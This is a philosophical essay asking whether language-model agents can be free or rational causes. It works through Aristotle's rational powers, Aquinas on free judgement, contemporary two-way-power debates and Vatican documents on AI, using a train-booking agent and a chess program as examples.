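# Can an AI system be a free or rational cause? Determinism, reasons and the intentional stance

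## What is being asked about AI systems

Philosophers since Aristotle have divided causes in two ways. The first is by whether a cause, once everything it needs for acting is in place, can produce only one effect or could still hold back or do something else. The second is by whether it acts because of what it is, as fire heats whatever is next to it, or because of reasons it grasps. For most of that history, the examples were fire and stones on one side and human beings on the other, with animals somewhere in between. Computer programs that plan, buy things and produce explanations of their purchases don't fit easily on either side, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to classify them.

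Suppose a user asks such a program to book her a cheap train from London to Edinburgh on Friday. The timetable offers a slow train for £35 and a fast one for £110. The program could buy either ticket or ask her how much her time is worth. It buys the slow ticket and writes in its closing message that it did so to save money. Did the program choose that ticket for a reason, or was the purchase only an effect, like a can dropping from a vending machine when a coin goes in? We cannot tell from the message alone, because a program could print the same sentence even if the price had played no part in the purchase.

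### How a language-model agent works

The program in the example is a language-model agent, which is a language model that other software runs in a loop, with tools and a memory, to carry out a task. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It passes the sequence through many layers of arithmetic and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, with higher scores for likelier continuations. Other code then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by the scores (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the function again. The program produces the sentence about saving money this way, one token at a time.

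Developers set the weights by training. The model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The resulting model continues text well but does not follow instructions reliably until developers train it further by reward. In this stage, the model generates answers or whole attempts at a task, and people, another model or an automatic check grade them. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make outputs like the well-graded ones more probable. An attempt that ended with the right ticket at a low price would earn a high grade. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, so any tendency the agent has to choose cheap tickets lies in those weights and in the text it is processing.

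The surrounding software gives the model the user's request, a description of the tools (search the timetable, buy a ticket, send the user a message) and a record of the steps so far. When the model's output contains a correctly formatted call to a tool, the software carries out the call, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. For the Edinburgh journey, the model first calls the timetable search, which returns two trains and their prices. On the next run, it may write a few lines comparing them and then call the tool for buying a ticket. Which of the three possible outcomes occurs depends on a few tokens, the ones that name the slow train, the fast train or the tool for messaging the user.

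### Causes, agents and the two questions

The kind of cause at issue is traditionally called an efficient cause. In *Selection from Aristotle*, a translated chapter of his *Physics*, Aristotle describes it as the primary source of a change or of a coming to rest, and gives as examples a man who offers advice and the father of a child. It is one of four kinds of cause. For a bronze statue, the other three are the bronze, the shape, and the finished statue as the purpose of the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* adds that the most accurate answer to what produces the statue is the art of bronze-casting, which the artisan has mastered, and that unrelated facts about her, such as being somebody's daughter, don't explain the statue.

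The train ticket has several efficient causes. The user who typed the request corresponds to Aristotle's adviser, and the developers who trained the model contributed earlier. The disputed case is the running program, in particular its trained ability to find and buy tickets, which is the closest thing it has to the artisan's skill.

The word "agent" is little help here because its meaning varies so much. In its widest sense, an agent is anything that acts, and medieval writers applied the term to fire as well as people. Computer scientists use it almost as broadly. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) quotes a standard textbook that describes AI as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". Philosophers usually mean something narrower, an intentional agent, which List defines as an entity that can act towards goals on the basis of states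 such as beliefs and desires. Such states are about something, as a belief might be about prices. The booking program is an agent in the computer scientists' sense, but that doesn't settle whether it is an intentional agent.

Two questions about the program then need separate answers. The first is whether it is a determined or a free cause. Once all the conditions for its acting are in place, a determined cause can produce only one effect, while a free cause could act, not act, or act otherwise. The second is whether it acts by nature or from reasons. A natural cause produces the one effect that its nature fixes in the circumstances. A rational cause acts because of reasons it grasps, and authors differ on what grasping requires. The table shows the possible combinations of answers. Its left-hand column covers slightly more than natural causes, because something might have neither reasons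 nor a fixed effect.

| | Grasps no reasons | Acts because of reasons it grasps |
|---|---|---|
| **Determined cause** | Fire heating a pan | A person whose own view of her options fixes what she does |
| **Free cause** | An atom that swerves from its path although nothing makes it swerve | A person who takes the course she has most reason to take, and could at that moment have taken another |

People who treat the two questions as one tend to miss the top right-hand cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) summarises the position of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who held that prior causes determine all human action, but that our actions are still "up to us" when the determining factors are our own choices, grounded in how we perceive the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives an everyday example. A football game is starting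 on television, Ted remembers other pleasant Saturdays, he feels a bit thirsty, and he goes to the fridge for a beer. Someone might list the first three facts as the causes of his going, but they also look like good reasons to go.

The swerving atom comes from Epicurus, who supposed that atoms occasionally depart from their usual paths. Scholars dispute whether he meant these swerves to explain human freedom. An atom is a free cause only in the thin sense that more than one thing could have happened, and many would not call it free at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives a modern example of the last cell. Elena sees fairly strong reasons for one course and somewhat weaker reasons for another. Her recognition of the stronger reasons causes her decision, but until she makes it, there is a chance that she will not.

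If nature contains real chance, replacing the computer's random-number routine with a physically random source would move the ticket purchase from the top row to the bottom row, but not from the left column to the right.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that a system's complete state and its laws fix everything it does next. Philosophers mostly discuss it as a thesis about the whole world, partly because outside influences can affect what a smaller system does. *Causal Determinism* describes Mary, who stays outdoors longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix that she would stay, since the starlight had not yet entered it. Similarly, the state of the booking program at nine o'clock does not fix what it will buy a minute later, because the prices arrive from the railway's website. For an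 open system like this, the complete state has to include whatever reaches it from outside.

Determinism differs from predictability. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow into large ones, so the system can follow fixed laws exactly and still be impossible to forecast. Some things are also easy to forecast whether or not determinism is true. Determinism also differs from fatalism, the idea that certain events will happen whatever anyone does. Under determinism, people's actions are among the causes of what happens, and if the user had not asked for a ticket, the program would not have bought one.

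Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments against it. The first is that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, and determinism leaves only one possible future for a given past and given laws. The second is that people act freely only if they are the ultimate source of what they do, and under determinism conditions sufficient for every act existed long before the person was born. The booking program's acts have a much more recent outside source, since other parties supplied both its weights and the request. Some compatibilists reply that people can do otherwise in the sense that matters even in a deterministic world. Others deny that free will requires alternatives or being the ultimate source of one's acts.

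Incompatibilists accept at least one of the two arguments. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that determinism is false and that some people have free will (the name has no connection to political libertarianism). Hard determinists accept determinism and conclude that nobody has free will. Libertarians face a problem about luck. If a man decides to steal but could have decided not to, with everything about him and the world the same up to that moment, then nothing about him beforehand seems to explain why he decided to steal rather than not to. In a survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

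A free cause, as defined above, could act otherwise with all the conditions for its acting in place, so a determined cause is never a free cause. A compatibilist who says that a determined person has free will is therefore using "free" in a different, less demanding sense. Compatibilism is also only a claim about what is possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* points out that someone can accept both compatibilism and determinism without concluding that anybody actually has free will. Nor does compatibilism imply that fire is free, or that a program is free merely because it is deterministic.

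Many compatibilists distinguish a determined person from a fire by the person's ability to respond to reasons, so the second question is part of the first. The encyclopedia illustrates this reasons-responsive view with a woman called Allison, who is deciding whether to walk her dog. Her decision to go out is free if she would have decided differently on learning of a good reason to stay in, such as a blizzard. If someone has brainwashed her into walking the dog at that hour, news of the blizzard makes no difference and her decision is not free. We can test the booking program in a similar way by swapping the two prices. If it now buys the fast train, its purchases respond to price, at least in this case. It is harder to say whether responding to price amounts to grasping a reason, and the answer depends on what grasping requires.

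Exchanging the prices also bears on a second difficulty, telling which of several reasons actually produced an action. *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a woman who wants both to fetch her glasses from a friend's room and to wake him, and who goes in knowing she will do both. Philosophers who explain action causally say she went in for her glasses only if her desire to fetch them helped cause her to go in. Suppose the railway's website lists the slow train first. Then its lower price and its place in the list both favour it, but the program's message mentions only one of them. The slow train was cheaper, and that would have been a good reason for anyone to take it, but neither fact shows that the program bought the ticket because of the price.

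### Three descriptions of one purchase

An intentional description treats the program as an agent that wants to save money and believes the slow train is cheaper. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour with such descriptions. A functional description identifies a state by what it does, whatever it is made of, so a state counts as a preference for low prices if it takes in information about prices and steers purchases accordingly. A mechanistic description mentions only parts and their operations, such as weights, scores, a random draw and a call to the ticket tool. All three could be true of the same purchase, just as a person's vote can be explained in terms of her opinions or her neurons. But they justify different conclusions about reasons and freedom.

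### What the answer affects

People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. List, drawing on work about explanation in AI, gives the example of asking why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction rather than stopping. The user in the train example wants to know why she has the slow train rather than the fast one. "Because it was £75 cheaper" is an explanation she can use, unlike a complete record of the model's arithmetic. But it is worth having only if it is correct, which depends on what caused the purchase.

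She also has to decide whether to let the program book for her again. If it bought the slow ticket because that one was cheaper, she can expect it to buy the fast one whenever that is cheaper, and she can change what it buys by telling it that her time matters. If it bought a ticket for the first train on the list and then printed the kind of explanation that usually follows a purchase, she can't rely on either.

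Suppose the slow train makes her miss a job interview. The *Free Will* article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes causal from moral responsibility using the example of a falling branch that breaks a car window. The branch caused the damage, but nobody blames it. How much blame remains for the developers, the company that offered the service and the user who wrote "cheaply" depends partly on whether the program is like the branch. Timaite and Castelle warn in *Agents without Agency* that firms have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the firm to the model. They see agency as a status that people attribute to one another in social settings, along with accountability. They think it is a mistake to look for agency as a property inside a model. List treats agency as a real capacity of a system, but he also separates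 it from blame. He holds that moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought, which great apes largely lack even if they have free will.

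## Aristotle on rational and natural powers

In *Metaphysics* Theta (the ninth book), Aristotle divides powers into rational and non-rational ones. Later arguments about natural and free causes draw heavily on two short chapters of that book. For Aristotle, a power is a source of change in something else, as a fire's heat is a source of warmth in a pan. A doctor who treats herself also fits the definition, because she acts as a doctor on herself as a patient. Fire is a natural cause, and a doctor using her medical knowledge is Aristotle's main example of a rational one.

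Philosophers now use the term "two-way power" for a single power that its owner can exercise in either of two opposed ways. The *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy* traces the idea back before Aristotle to Plato's *Hippias Minor*, where Socrates argues that only an arithmetician can reliably lie about sums, because someone ignorant of arithmetic who tries to lie may give the right answer by mistake.

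### One account, two results

A hot thing can only heat, but medicine can produce both disease and health. Aristotle explains this by saying that medicine is knowledge, and that to know something is to have an account of it (in Greek, a *logos*), a statement of what it is. The account of health also serves for disease, because disease is the privation of health, meaning its absence from a body that could have it. Campbell (2026) gives an ancient example in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*. If health is the right proportion of hot and wet elements in a living body, disease is the lack of that proportion, so a doctor who knows what health is also knows what disease is.

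Aristotle adds that the account applies to health in its own right and to disease only indirectly, by negation. Campbell connects this with a general view of opposites, on which there is one right balance and the countless ways of missing it have nothing else in common. So we can define health directly, but disease only by saying what it lacks.

Another passage of the *Metaphysics* describes how a doctor gets from the account of health to a treatment. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle's Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, divides the process into thinking and production. The doctor reasons that the patient will be healthy if his body is in an even state, that it will be in an even state if it is warm, and that she can warm him now. The treatment then follows the same steps in reverse, from warming to health. If she wanted to harm him, she could start from the same account and look for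 a way to disturb the even state.

Fire has no such starting point. It makes other things hot by being hot itself. Campbell points out that medicine cannot work like that, because the doctor's knowledge would then have to be both healthy and diseased, and contraries can't belong to the same thing at once.

### Why desire has to decide

The fifth chapter is about when powers act. When a fire meets a pan in the right conditions, the fire must heat and the pan must grow hot. A doctor's knowledge is a rational power that can produce either health or disease. If meeting a patient triggered it in the same way, she would have to make him well and ill at the same time. Since this is impossible, Aristotle concludes that something else, desire or choice, must determine which result she produces.

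The argument depends on the doctor having a single power both to heal and to harm. Grgić considers the objection that she has the power to heal at one time and the power to harm at another. Her knowledge could then act automatically without producing both results together. But this would replace the single power with two simpler ones, and Aristotle has just argued that medicine is a single power.

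Aristotle says that once someone with a rational power desires one of its results, he must produce it, provided he is in the circumstances the power requires. He sees no need to add "if nothing external prevents it", because those circumstances already include the absence of obstacles. Someone who wants two contrary results at once will not produce both, because he never had a power to produce them together.

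Whether a doctor is a free cause in the sense used so far therefore depends on what counts as a condition for her acting. If her desire is one of the conditions, she can do only one thing once they are all in place, and she is a determined cause who acts from reasons. The classicist W. D. Ross read the chapter this way in 1924. In a note that Campbell quotes, Ross denies that Aristotle thought exactly the same cause could have opposite results. He explains the different results by the desire that accompanies the same medical knowledge, which is a desire to cure in one case and to kill in the other. I find no argument in the chapter about whether the doctor could have had a different desire.

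Medieval writers took up that question. On one reading of Aquinas, the will accepts whatever conclusion a person reaches by deliberating, while Scotus holds that the will itself has the power to choose either option.

### Choice and what is up to us

Aristotle says more about choice in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. As Campbell reconstructs the argument, things come about through nature, necessity, chance or human beings, and Aristotle calls those that human beings cause "up to us". We deliberate only about these. A person who deliberates starts from an end and looks for a means they can take now, and choice is the desire to take that means.

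On this view, a doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to heal. Grgić accepts this, although he calls it controversial. A doctor can ask herself whether to treat a particular patient, but then she is not deliberating as a doctor. She may be thinking as someone who wants revenge, and may conclude that her medical knowledge is the best means to it. Aristotle holds that only adult human beings choose in this sense, while children and animals act voluntarily, from desire.

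In the third book, Aristotle says that where it is up to us to act, it is also up to us not to act. He is trying to show that vice is up to us as well as virtue, but the remark has had a long influence, and out of context it looks like a description of a free cause. He has already argued that virtuous actions are up to us. If acting in some situation would be virtuous, then failing to act would be vicious, so he needs only the further point that we are also the cause of our failures to act. Campbell compares this to Aristotle's example of a ship's captain whose absence causes a wreck. We can say that the captain caused the wreck without supposing that he had one special power which he could exercise either by steering or by staying away.

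Grgić gives "up to us" an even more modest meaning. Laying the foundations is up to a builder when it is the step he can take now, and putting on the roof will be up to him later. This meaning does not require that he could equally have left the foundations unlaid when he laid them.

### What the two ways are

Several contemporary philosophers think two-way powers distinguish agents from everything else, but they disagree about what the two ways are. For Maria Alvarez and Helen Steward, they are acting and not acting. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, says an agent can exercise such a power or not at a given moment, even with all prior conditions held fixed. In the right conditions, water in contact with copper sulphate can only dissolve it, whereas a person with the ability and the opportunity to sing may sing or not. Steward believes such powers rule out determinism, but Alvarez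 has explored ways of making them compatible with it.

Steward once held that radium has a two-way power because an atom may or may not emit a particle at a given moment, but she now thinks that chance is not enough. We can get water to dissolve salt at noon by adding salt then, but we cannot get a radium atom to emit a particle at noon, and if it does, nothing about the atom explains why it happened then. She concludes that the atom has no power to emit at that particular time, and that only living things have two-way powers.

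Kim Frost thinks the two ways of a two-way power are contrary results, such as health and disease. Steward sets out Frost's dilemma for anyone who believes in such powers. If a single description covers everything the power is a power to do, it is really a one-way power, and if no single description does, it looks like two one-way powers under one name. Frost's answer relies on the doctor's knowledge, which explains both results. To get from healing to harming, he writes, "one just reverses relevant orders of reasoning". In a 2026 paper, Frost adds that the knowledge has to be systematic and that Aristotle's two-way powers have little to do with freedom.

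Steward escapes the dilemma differently. She accepts that singing is the only way to exercise the power to sing. The power is two-way because the singer may or may not sing when she has the opportunity. Steward also doubts that Frost's account extends far beyond medicine. Someone can use her knowledge of French to do harm, but it is hard to say what would be the privation of French as disease is the privation of health.

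Campbell rejects both interpretations of Aristotle. He argues that to exercise a rational power is to know something, and that the power's two sides are the two things known. His main evidence is that Aristotle often says the same knowledge covers both members of a pair of opposites, even in sciences that produce nothing. The study of being, for example, covers both the equal and the unequal. Knowledge alone doesn't move anyone to act, which is why someone can know medicine and not be healing anyone. To make a patient well or ill, a doctor needs a second source of change, her desire, and she starts deliberating from her account of health.

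This fits Aristotle's explanation in the second chapter, which is entirely about what an account discloses. It fits less easily with his definition of a power as a source of change in something else, or with his comparison between medicine and heat, since heat brings about a change. Campbell acknowledges both difficulties. His case against Steward's use of Aristotle is stronger. She cites a line in the fifth chapter about what "the animal" desires as a sign that Aristotle had more than human reasoning in mind. Campbell replies that the Greek has no word for "animal" there, and that the next sentence is about whatever has a rational power. Steward's own theory could be true even if Aristotle never held it.

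*Aristotle on μετὰ λόγου capacities and voluntary animal locomotion. Part two* (the Greek words mean "with an account") also argues for extending Aristotle's two-way powers to animals, but on other grounds. It claims that an animal's power to move about resembles medicine in that it needs a desire to set it off and the desire determines which of two contrary directions the movement takes. On this interpretation, Aristotle's remarks about knowledge explain only cases like medicine, and an animal can have a two-way power without an account.

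### A chess program that can play to lose

A conventional chess program has an evaluation function, which gives each position a higher number the better it is for the program's side. The program works through possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose three moves score +2, 0 and −9, the last because it gives away the queen. The program plays the first. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of every score, they become −2, 0 and +9, and the program gives away its queen and soon loses to any opponent who is trying to win.

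This looks like a power of contraries in Frost's sense. One set of scores explains both the wins and the losses, and the losses are not accidental. A weak program loses because its scores are poor, but the reversed program loses more reliably the better its scores are, much as the arithmetician can lie about a sum more reliably than someone who doesn't know the answer. A thermostat also produces opposite results, turning the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one, but the temperature alone determines which result occurs, and neither result depends on an account of anything.

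The program's scores serve partly as an account, but they fall short of Frost's systematic knowledge. They estimate who will win if both sides are trying to. If both sides are trying to lose, giving away the queen is usually a mistake, because it takes strong pieces to force an unwilling opponent to deliver checkmate. A person who understood chess could work this out from the rules, but giving the queen away still gets a high score when the program's scores are reversed. A programmer could write a second evaluation function for this other game, but the program would then have two one-way powers, which is the second half of Frost's dilemma.

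Campbell's interpretation fits the structure of the program best. A ranking of positions from best to worst is also a ranking from worst to best, so one evaluation covers both ends. The evaluation also produces no action by itself. Many people use chess software only to analyse finished games, and the program prints scores without playing any moves, like a doctor who knows medicine but is treating nobody. But Campbell is describing knowledge, and the fact that a program can compute a ranking doesn't settle whether it knows anything.

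By Steward's standard the program has no two-way power, because it can play only one move once the position, the code and the sign are fixed. If it broke ties between equally good moves with a physically random number, more than one move would be possible, but her argument about radium suggests that this would be chance and not a power of the program. Alvarez's version is less strict, since determinism alone would not rule out a two-way power.

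The minus sign, or its absence, is the obvious candidate for the deciding desire. The position and the scores do not determine whether the program should play the highest-scoring move or the lowest, and it cannot play both. Once the sign determines which, the program has to play that move, just as Aristotle's doctor has to act once she has a decisive desire. Steward would not accept the comparison, because the sign is a separate condition that must be in place before the move, as a certain temperature might be for a chemical reaction. She suggests that an agent's desire is not such a condition, and that saying someone wanted to do what she did is another way of saying that she did it voluntarily. She doubts, however, that Aristotle ever held this view of desire.

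Even if the sign functions as a desire, it is not a choice in Aristotle's sense, because the program did not arrive at it by deliberating. A doctor, as a doctor, does not deliberate about whether to heal either. But she is also a person with other ends, and for the sake of one of them she can decide to use her knowledge to heal, to harm or not at all. The chess program has no other ends on which to base a choice of sign. The programmer who reversed the sign may have wanted to let a child win, and in that case the program's role is closer to the medical art's than to the doctor's.

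## Aquinas on free judgement, animal instinct and clockwork

Aristotle's doctor has to heal once she wants to heal and the circumstances are right, which leaves open whether she could have wanted something else. In *Summa Theologiae*, a thirteenth-century theology textbook, Aquinas considers the judgement behind the desire. People want to do a thing because they have judged it worth doing. If the judgement could have come out differently, so could the desire and the action.

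Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) was an Italian friar who took much of his theory of choice from Aristotle. He says that humans have *liberum arbitrium* and animals do not. Translators usually call this "free will" or "free choice", but he explains it as a free judgement about whether to act.

### The stone, the sheep and the human being

Aquinas begins with a practical point. If people had no free judgement, it would be useless to advise them, give them orders, or reward and punish them. He then argues that they have it because they can reason:

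1. Some things act without judging anything, as a stone falls.
2. Some things act on a judgement that is not free. A sheep that sees a wolf judges that it should run, but the judgement comes from natural instinct.
3. A human being also judges that something is worth seeking or avoiding, but reaches a judgement about a particular act by comparing, which is the work of reason.
4. In contingent matters, meaning those that could turn out in more than one way, reason can follow opposite courses.
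5. Particular actions are contingent matters.
6. So nothing fixes a person's judgement about a particular action to one conclusion, and she judges freely.

To support the fourth premise, Aquinas points to debates and speeches, where both sides argue from plausible premises and neither can prove its case. A proof in geometry is different, because anyone who follows it has to accept the conclusion. Choosing a train is more like a debate, because a traveller can make a decent case both for saving £75 and for arriving early.

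Aquinas explains in the *Summa*'s *Question 13. Choice* why a person can choose either way in such cases. Every particular good thing is good in one respect and lacking in another, and a person can attend to either. Only complete happiness lacks nothing, so everyone wants it by necessity. An objector argues that a hungry man can't move towards one of two equally appetising portions of food, so he is even less able to choose something that looks worse, and must always choose whatever looks best. Aquinas replies that nothing stops the man from thinking of some respect in which one portion is better. What looks best to him therefore depends partly on what he considers.

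The weak step is from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Good arguments on both sides do not show that this person, with her memories and her mood on Friday morning, could have reached either conclusion. A court case can be finely balanced and still come before a judge whose temperament makes her verdict certain. Aquinas accepts that temperament inclines people, but says that these inclinations are subject to reason's judgement. This answers the objection only if temperament and circumstances have not already fixed what reason will conclude.

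### Judging one's own judgement

Aquinas says more about this in Question 24 of an earlier work, *De Veritate* ("On Truth"), where he argues that freedom depends entirely on how a creature knows things. He says that desire follows judgement, and action follows desire unless something gets in the way. If something other than the creature fixes its judgement, it therefore fixes the desire and the action too, as when an angry dog has to bark and give chase.

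Aquinas allows animals "a sort of conditional freedom". A dog can chase if it judges that it should, and hold back if it does not. Some compatibilists think that a person needs no more than this to have been able to do otherwise. Aquinas thinks this is not enough, because nature has settled which judgement the dog will make. He compares animals to falling stones. A stone's heaviness is inside it but comes from whatever produced the stone, and the same is true of an animal's judgement.

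According to Aquinas, a judgement is in someone's power to the extent that she can judge it. To do this, she has to know what she is judging, the standard she is judging it by, and how the two are related. A traveller who has decided on the slow train because it is cheap can ask whether that is a good enough reason when she has an interview at one o'clock. A sheep that sees a wolf cannot ask whether the animal's being a wolf is a good enough reason to run, because the sheep doesn't know the basis of its own judgement.

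Aquinas offers two signs that animals judge by instinct: all swallows build their nests alike, and bees are skilled only at making honeycombs. He adds a third in *De veritate*, in a reply about reward and punishment. Whenever an animal meets a thing in the same way, it accepts or rejects it in the same way, but a person can take it or refuse it. A beaten dog does start to obey its trainer, but Aquinas says it obeys out of fear, because it remembers the beating and now sees the trainer as frightening.

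If temperament and circumstances also fix the traveller's judgement about whether cheapness should decide, reviewing her decision has not made it any more open, and neither would reviewing the review. A compatibilist could answer that her judgement is her own because she can correct it by standards she understands, whether or not her corrections are determined. Aquinas wants more than this, because he thinks both that reason reviews its own judgements and that nothing ties it to one conclusion about particular actions. Someone who accepted the first claim but rejected the second would be describing a rational cause that is still determined.

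Aquinas draws the same contrast when he discusses purpose in the *Summa* article *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?* He says that a voluntary act needs a source inside the agent and some knowledge of its end, or purpose. Imperfect knowledge is only awareness of the thing, as when a hungry sheep sees grass and moves towards it at once. Perfect knowledge includes understanding the thing as an end and seeing how the means relate to it, as when a shepherd moves the flock to better pasture so that it will fetch more at market. The shepherd can think about the end and the means and then act or not. Animals therefore act voluntarily, but only in an imperfect sense, and Aquinas reserves praise and blame for acts that are voluntary in the perfect sense.

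### The hound and the clocks

An objection in *Question 13* describes a hound that seems to do more than this. Chasing a stag, the hound comes to a place where it could follow any of three roads. It sniffs the first and then the second, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. It behaves as if it had reasoned that the stag took one of the three roads, but not the first or second, and so must have taken the third. Philosophers call this ancient example Chrysippus's dog, after the Stoic who held that determined actions can still be up to us.

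Aquinas replies that a thing can move in a rational order without having reason, as do an arrow in flight and "clocks and all engines put together by the art of man". The order in a clock comes from the clockmaker's reason, and natural things are related to God's art as clocks are to ours. The hound behaves cleverly because God gave it an inclination to act in an orderly way. Aquinas says we can tell that animals do not reason or choose because all animals of the same nature always act in the same way.

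This reply fits an ordinary computer program well. Suppose a user tells a booking program that exactly one of three morning trains has a seat left. The program checks two, finds them full, and books the third without checking it. If a programmer wrote an instruction to book the remaining train whenever the others are full, the programmer did the reasoning.

A language-model agent's behaviour comes from training, and nobody wrote that instruction into it. Its developers may be unable to explain how the weights lead from two full trains to the third. They are more like a dog breeder than a clockmaker, since a breeder can deliberately produce better trackers without knowing how a hound follows a scent.

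A follower of Aquinas could say that the reason lies with the people who wrote the training text, since many of them reasoned by exclusion and the model reproduces the order of their reasoning. This is a better answer than pointing to the developers, but it no longer resembles the case of the clock. Schoolchildren also learn to reason by exclusion from other people's examples, and we don't conclude that the teacher is doing all the reasoning. Whether the program has learned to reason or only repeats a pattern depends on what it does now, not on where the pattern came from.

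Even the original reply faces a difficulty. Aquinas thinks God also made human beings and moves their wills, and that this does not make their actions any less voluntary. So a thing can owe its order to a maker and still have reason of its own. The comparison with clocks shows that orderly behaviour does not prove that a thing reasons, and this holds for trained programs too. But to show that the hound does not reason, Aquinas needs his other claim, that animals of one kind all act alike.

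We can check that claim more closely than he did. If there were four roads, a hound that was excluding possibilities would sniff the third before running down the fourth, while one that only had a habit of running on after two failures would take the third without sniffing it. A tester could test the booking program similarly by adding a fourth train, or by telling it that the report on the first train was out of date. If it then checked the first train again, a rule about the last train on the list would no longer explain its behavior.

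### The three conditions and the train ticket

Aquinas's account gives three conditions for free judgement: the agent compares reasons, its judgement is open to opposite conclusions, and it can judge its own judgement. We can test whether the program that booked the slow train to Edinburgh meets part of each condition.

A tester could first check whether the program compares the trains. If the model writes a few lines comparing them before it buys a ticket, the tester could rewrite those lines to favour the fast train and see which ticket the program buys. If it still buys the slow one, the written comparison probably made no difference, although the model might have compared the trains in some other way in its arithmetic. The tester could also vary the prices, the journey times and the user's budget together, to find out whether the program weighs them against each other or follows only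 one. Neither test would show whether the program compares the trains as Aquinas thought people do. He thought the intellect considers things under a universal notion of good, which would explain how someone can weigh money against time at all.

The weaker sense of openness to opposites is easy to test. If the program buys the fast ticket when the user says her time matters, it can go either way depending on the reasons it receives. But this is only the conditional freedom that Aquinas grants to dogs. The stronger sense requires the judgement to be open while the request and the prices stay the same. Suppose a tester runs an identical request a hundred times, and the program buys the slow ticket eighty times and the fast one twenty times. The program then lacks one of Aquinas's signs of instinct, which is responding in the same way to the same thing. But the difference comes from the random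 draw between tokens, and Aquinas lists an argument for free choice on which chance cannot be the cause of human actions. Without the draw, and with the rest of the computation unchanged, the program would buy the same ticket every time.

Nobody can run this test on a person, because the person would remember the previous attempts. The claim that human judgement is open in the stronger sense therefore rests on Aquinas's argument about reason, which has the same weak step when applied to people.

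A developer could test whether the program can judge its own judgement by making it review its choice before paying. Suppose the user has mentioned her one o'clock interview, and the program first chooses a slow train that arrives at two. On review, it might write that price is the wrong criterion here and switch to the fast train. A fixed rule against late arrivals would produce the same switch, so the test needs cases that a rule-writer is unlikely to have foreseen. For example, the user's employer might pay only for fast trains, or she might want a long journey so that she can finish a report. If the program ignored ticket price when it didn't matter and still used it when it did, that would be some evidence that it can assess its standard for choosing as well as the trains. Experiments on self-monitoring address a separate question, whether a model describes its own processing accurately.

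Aquinas would still see a difference. He thinks reason turns back on its own act, whereas the program may only be reading a draft as it would read somebody else's. He also says that the intellect knows immaterially and is not the act of a bodily organ. A program could pass every test described here without meeting that requirement, but anyone who rejects the requirement needs another reason to deny that the program's review is real.

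Aquinas treated narrow skill, like that of bees, as a sign of instinct. A program that only plays chess resembles a bee in this respect. A language model can book trains, translate letters and write computer code, which removes one reason for classing it with the bees but does not prove that it reasons.

### The Vatican's note and later Church documents

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) applies this tradition to AI. The departments for doctrine and culture issued it jointly, and *AI and the Vatican* notes that its date, 28 January, is the feast of Aquinas. *Antiqua et Nova* follows Aquinas in treating intellect and reason as two ways one intelligence works. Intellect grasps a truth directly, and reason moves step by step to a judgement.

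In its note on AI, the Vatican objects that researchers define intelligence by function, asking only whether a system gives appropriate responses, however it produces them. The Turing test, for example, counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. The Vatican concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think". It also quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using defined criteria or statistical inference, while human beings can also decide in their hearts. Aquinas similarly says that a sheep that eats one kind of grass and refuses another does not choose, because its appetite naturally inclines to that grass.

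The Vatican also in effect updates the reply about clocks. It admits that deep neural networks make it hard to understand how a system reached a solution, and that people sometimes can't reconstruct the path an AI system followed. But it says that these systems still pursue goals that people gave them, through processes that their designers set up.

The Church has since returned to the subject. The International Theological Commission published *Quo vadis, humanitas?* in early 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, which the Pope signed on 15 May and the Vatican released on 25 May. An encyclical carries more authority in the Church than a note from two departments. The Xaverian Missionaries' *Magnifica Humanitas*, an introduction to the encyclical, includes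 freedom and consciousness among the questions that AI raises.

Catholic commentators continue to rely on the 2025 note. The National Catholic Register's *Ancient and New Wisdom on AI, One Year After 'Antiqua et Nova'* (2026) presents it as clearly distinguishing technological power from human intelligence. Some Thomists (philosophers who follow Aquinas) go further and argue that no physical process can fix what a thought means, which would rule out reasoning in any computer. Others have used Aquinas's remarks on the imperfectly voluntary to describe clever animals as having something like intention and choice without reason. This description is hard to extend to language-model agents, because Aquinas says that animals know their ends through their senses, and an agent that makes bookings, for example, has only text.

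The best reply to the Vatican starts from its concession that people cannot reconstruct the path from a request to a purchase. If so, they cannot inspect that path and report that it contains no comparison of reasons. It is fair to object to judging a system by its answers alone, but the remedy is to find out how the system produces them. Statistical training might produce such a comparison, so calling the process statistical does not settle whether it compares reasons. Assigned goals do not rule out judgement either. Aquinas holds that people choose the means to their last end, happiness, but not the end itself. Similarly, a program that did not choose to look for cheap tickets might still judge between ways of getting one.

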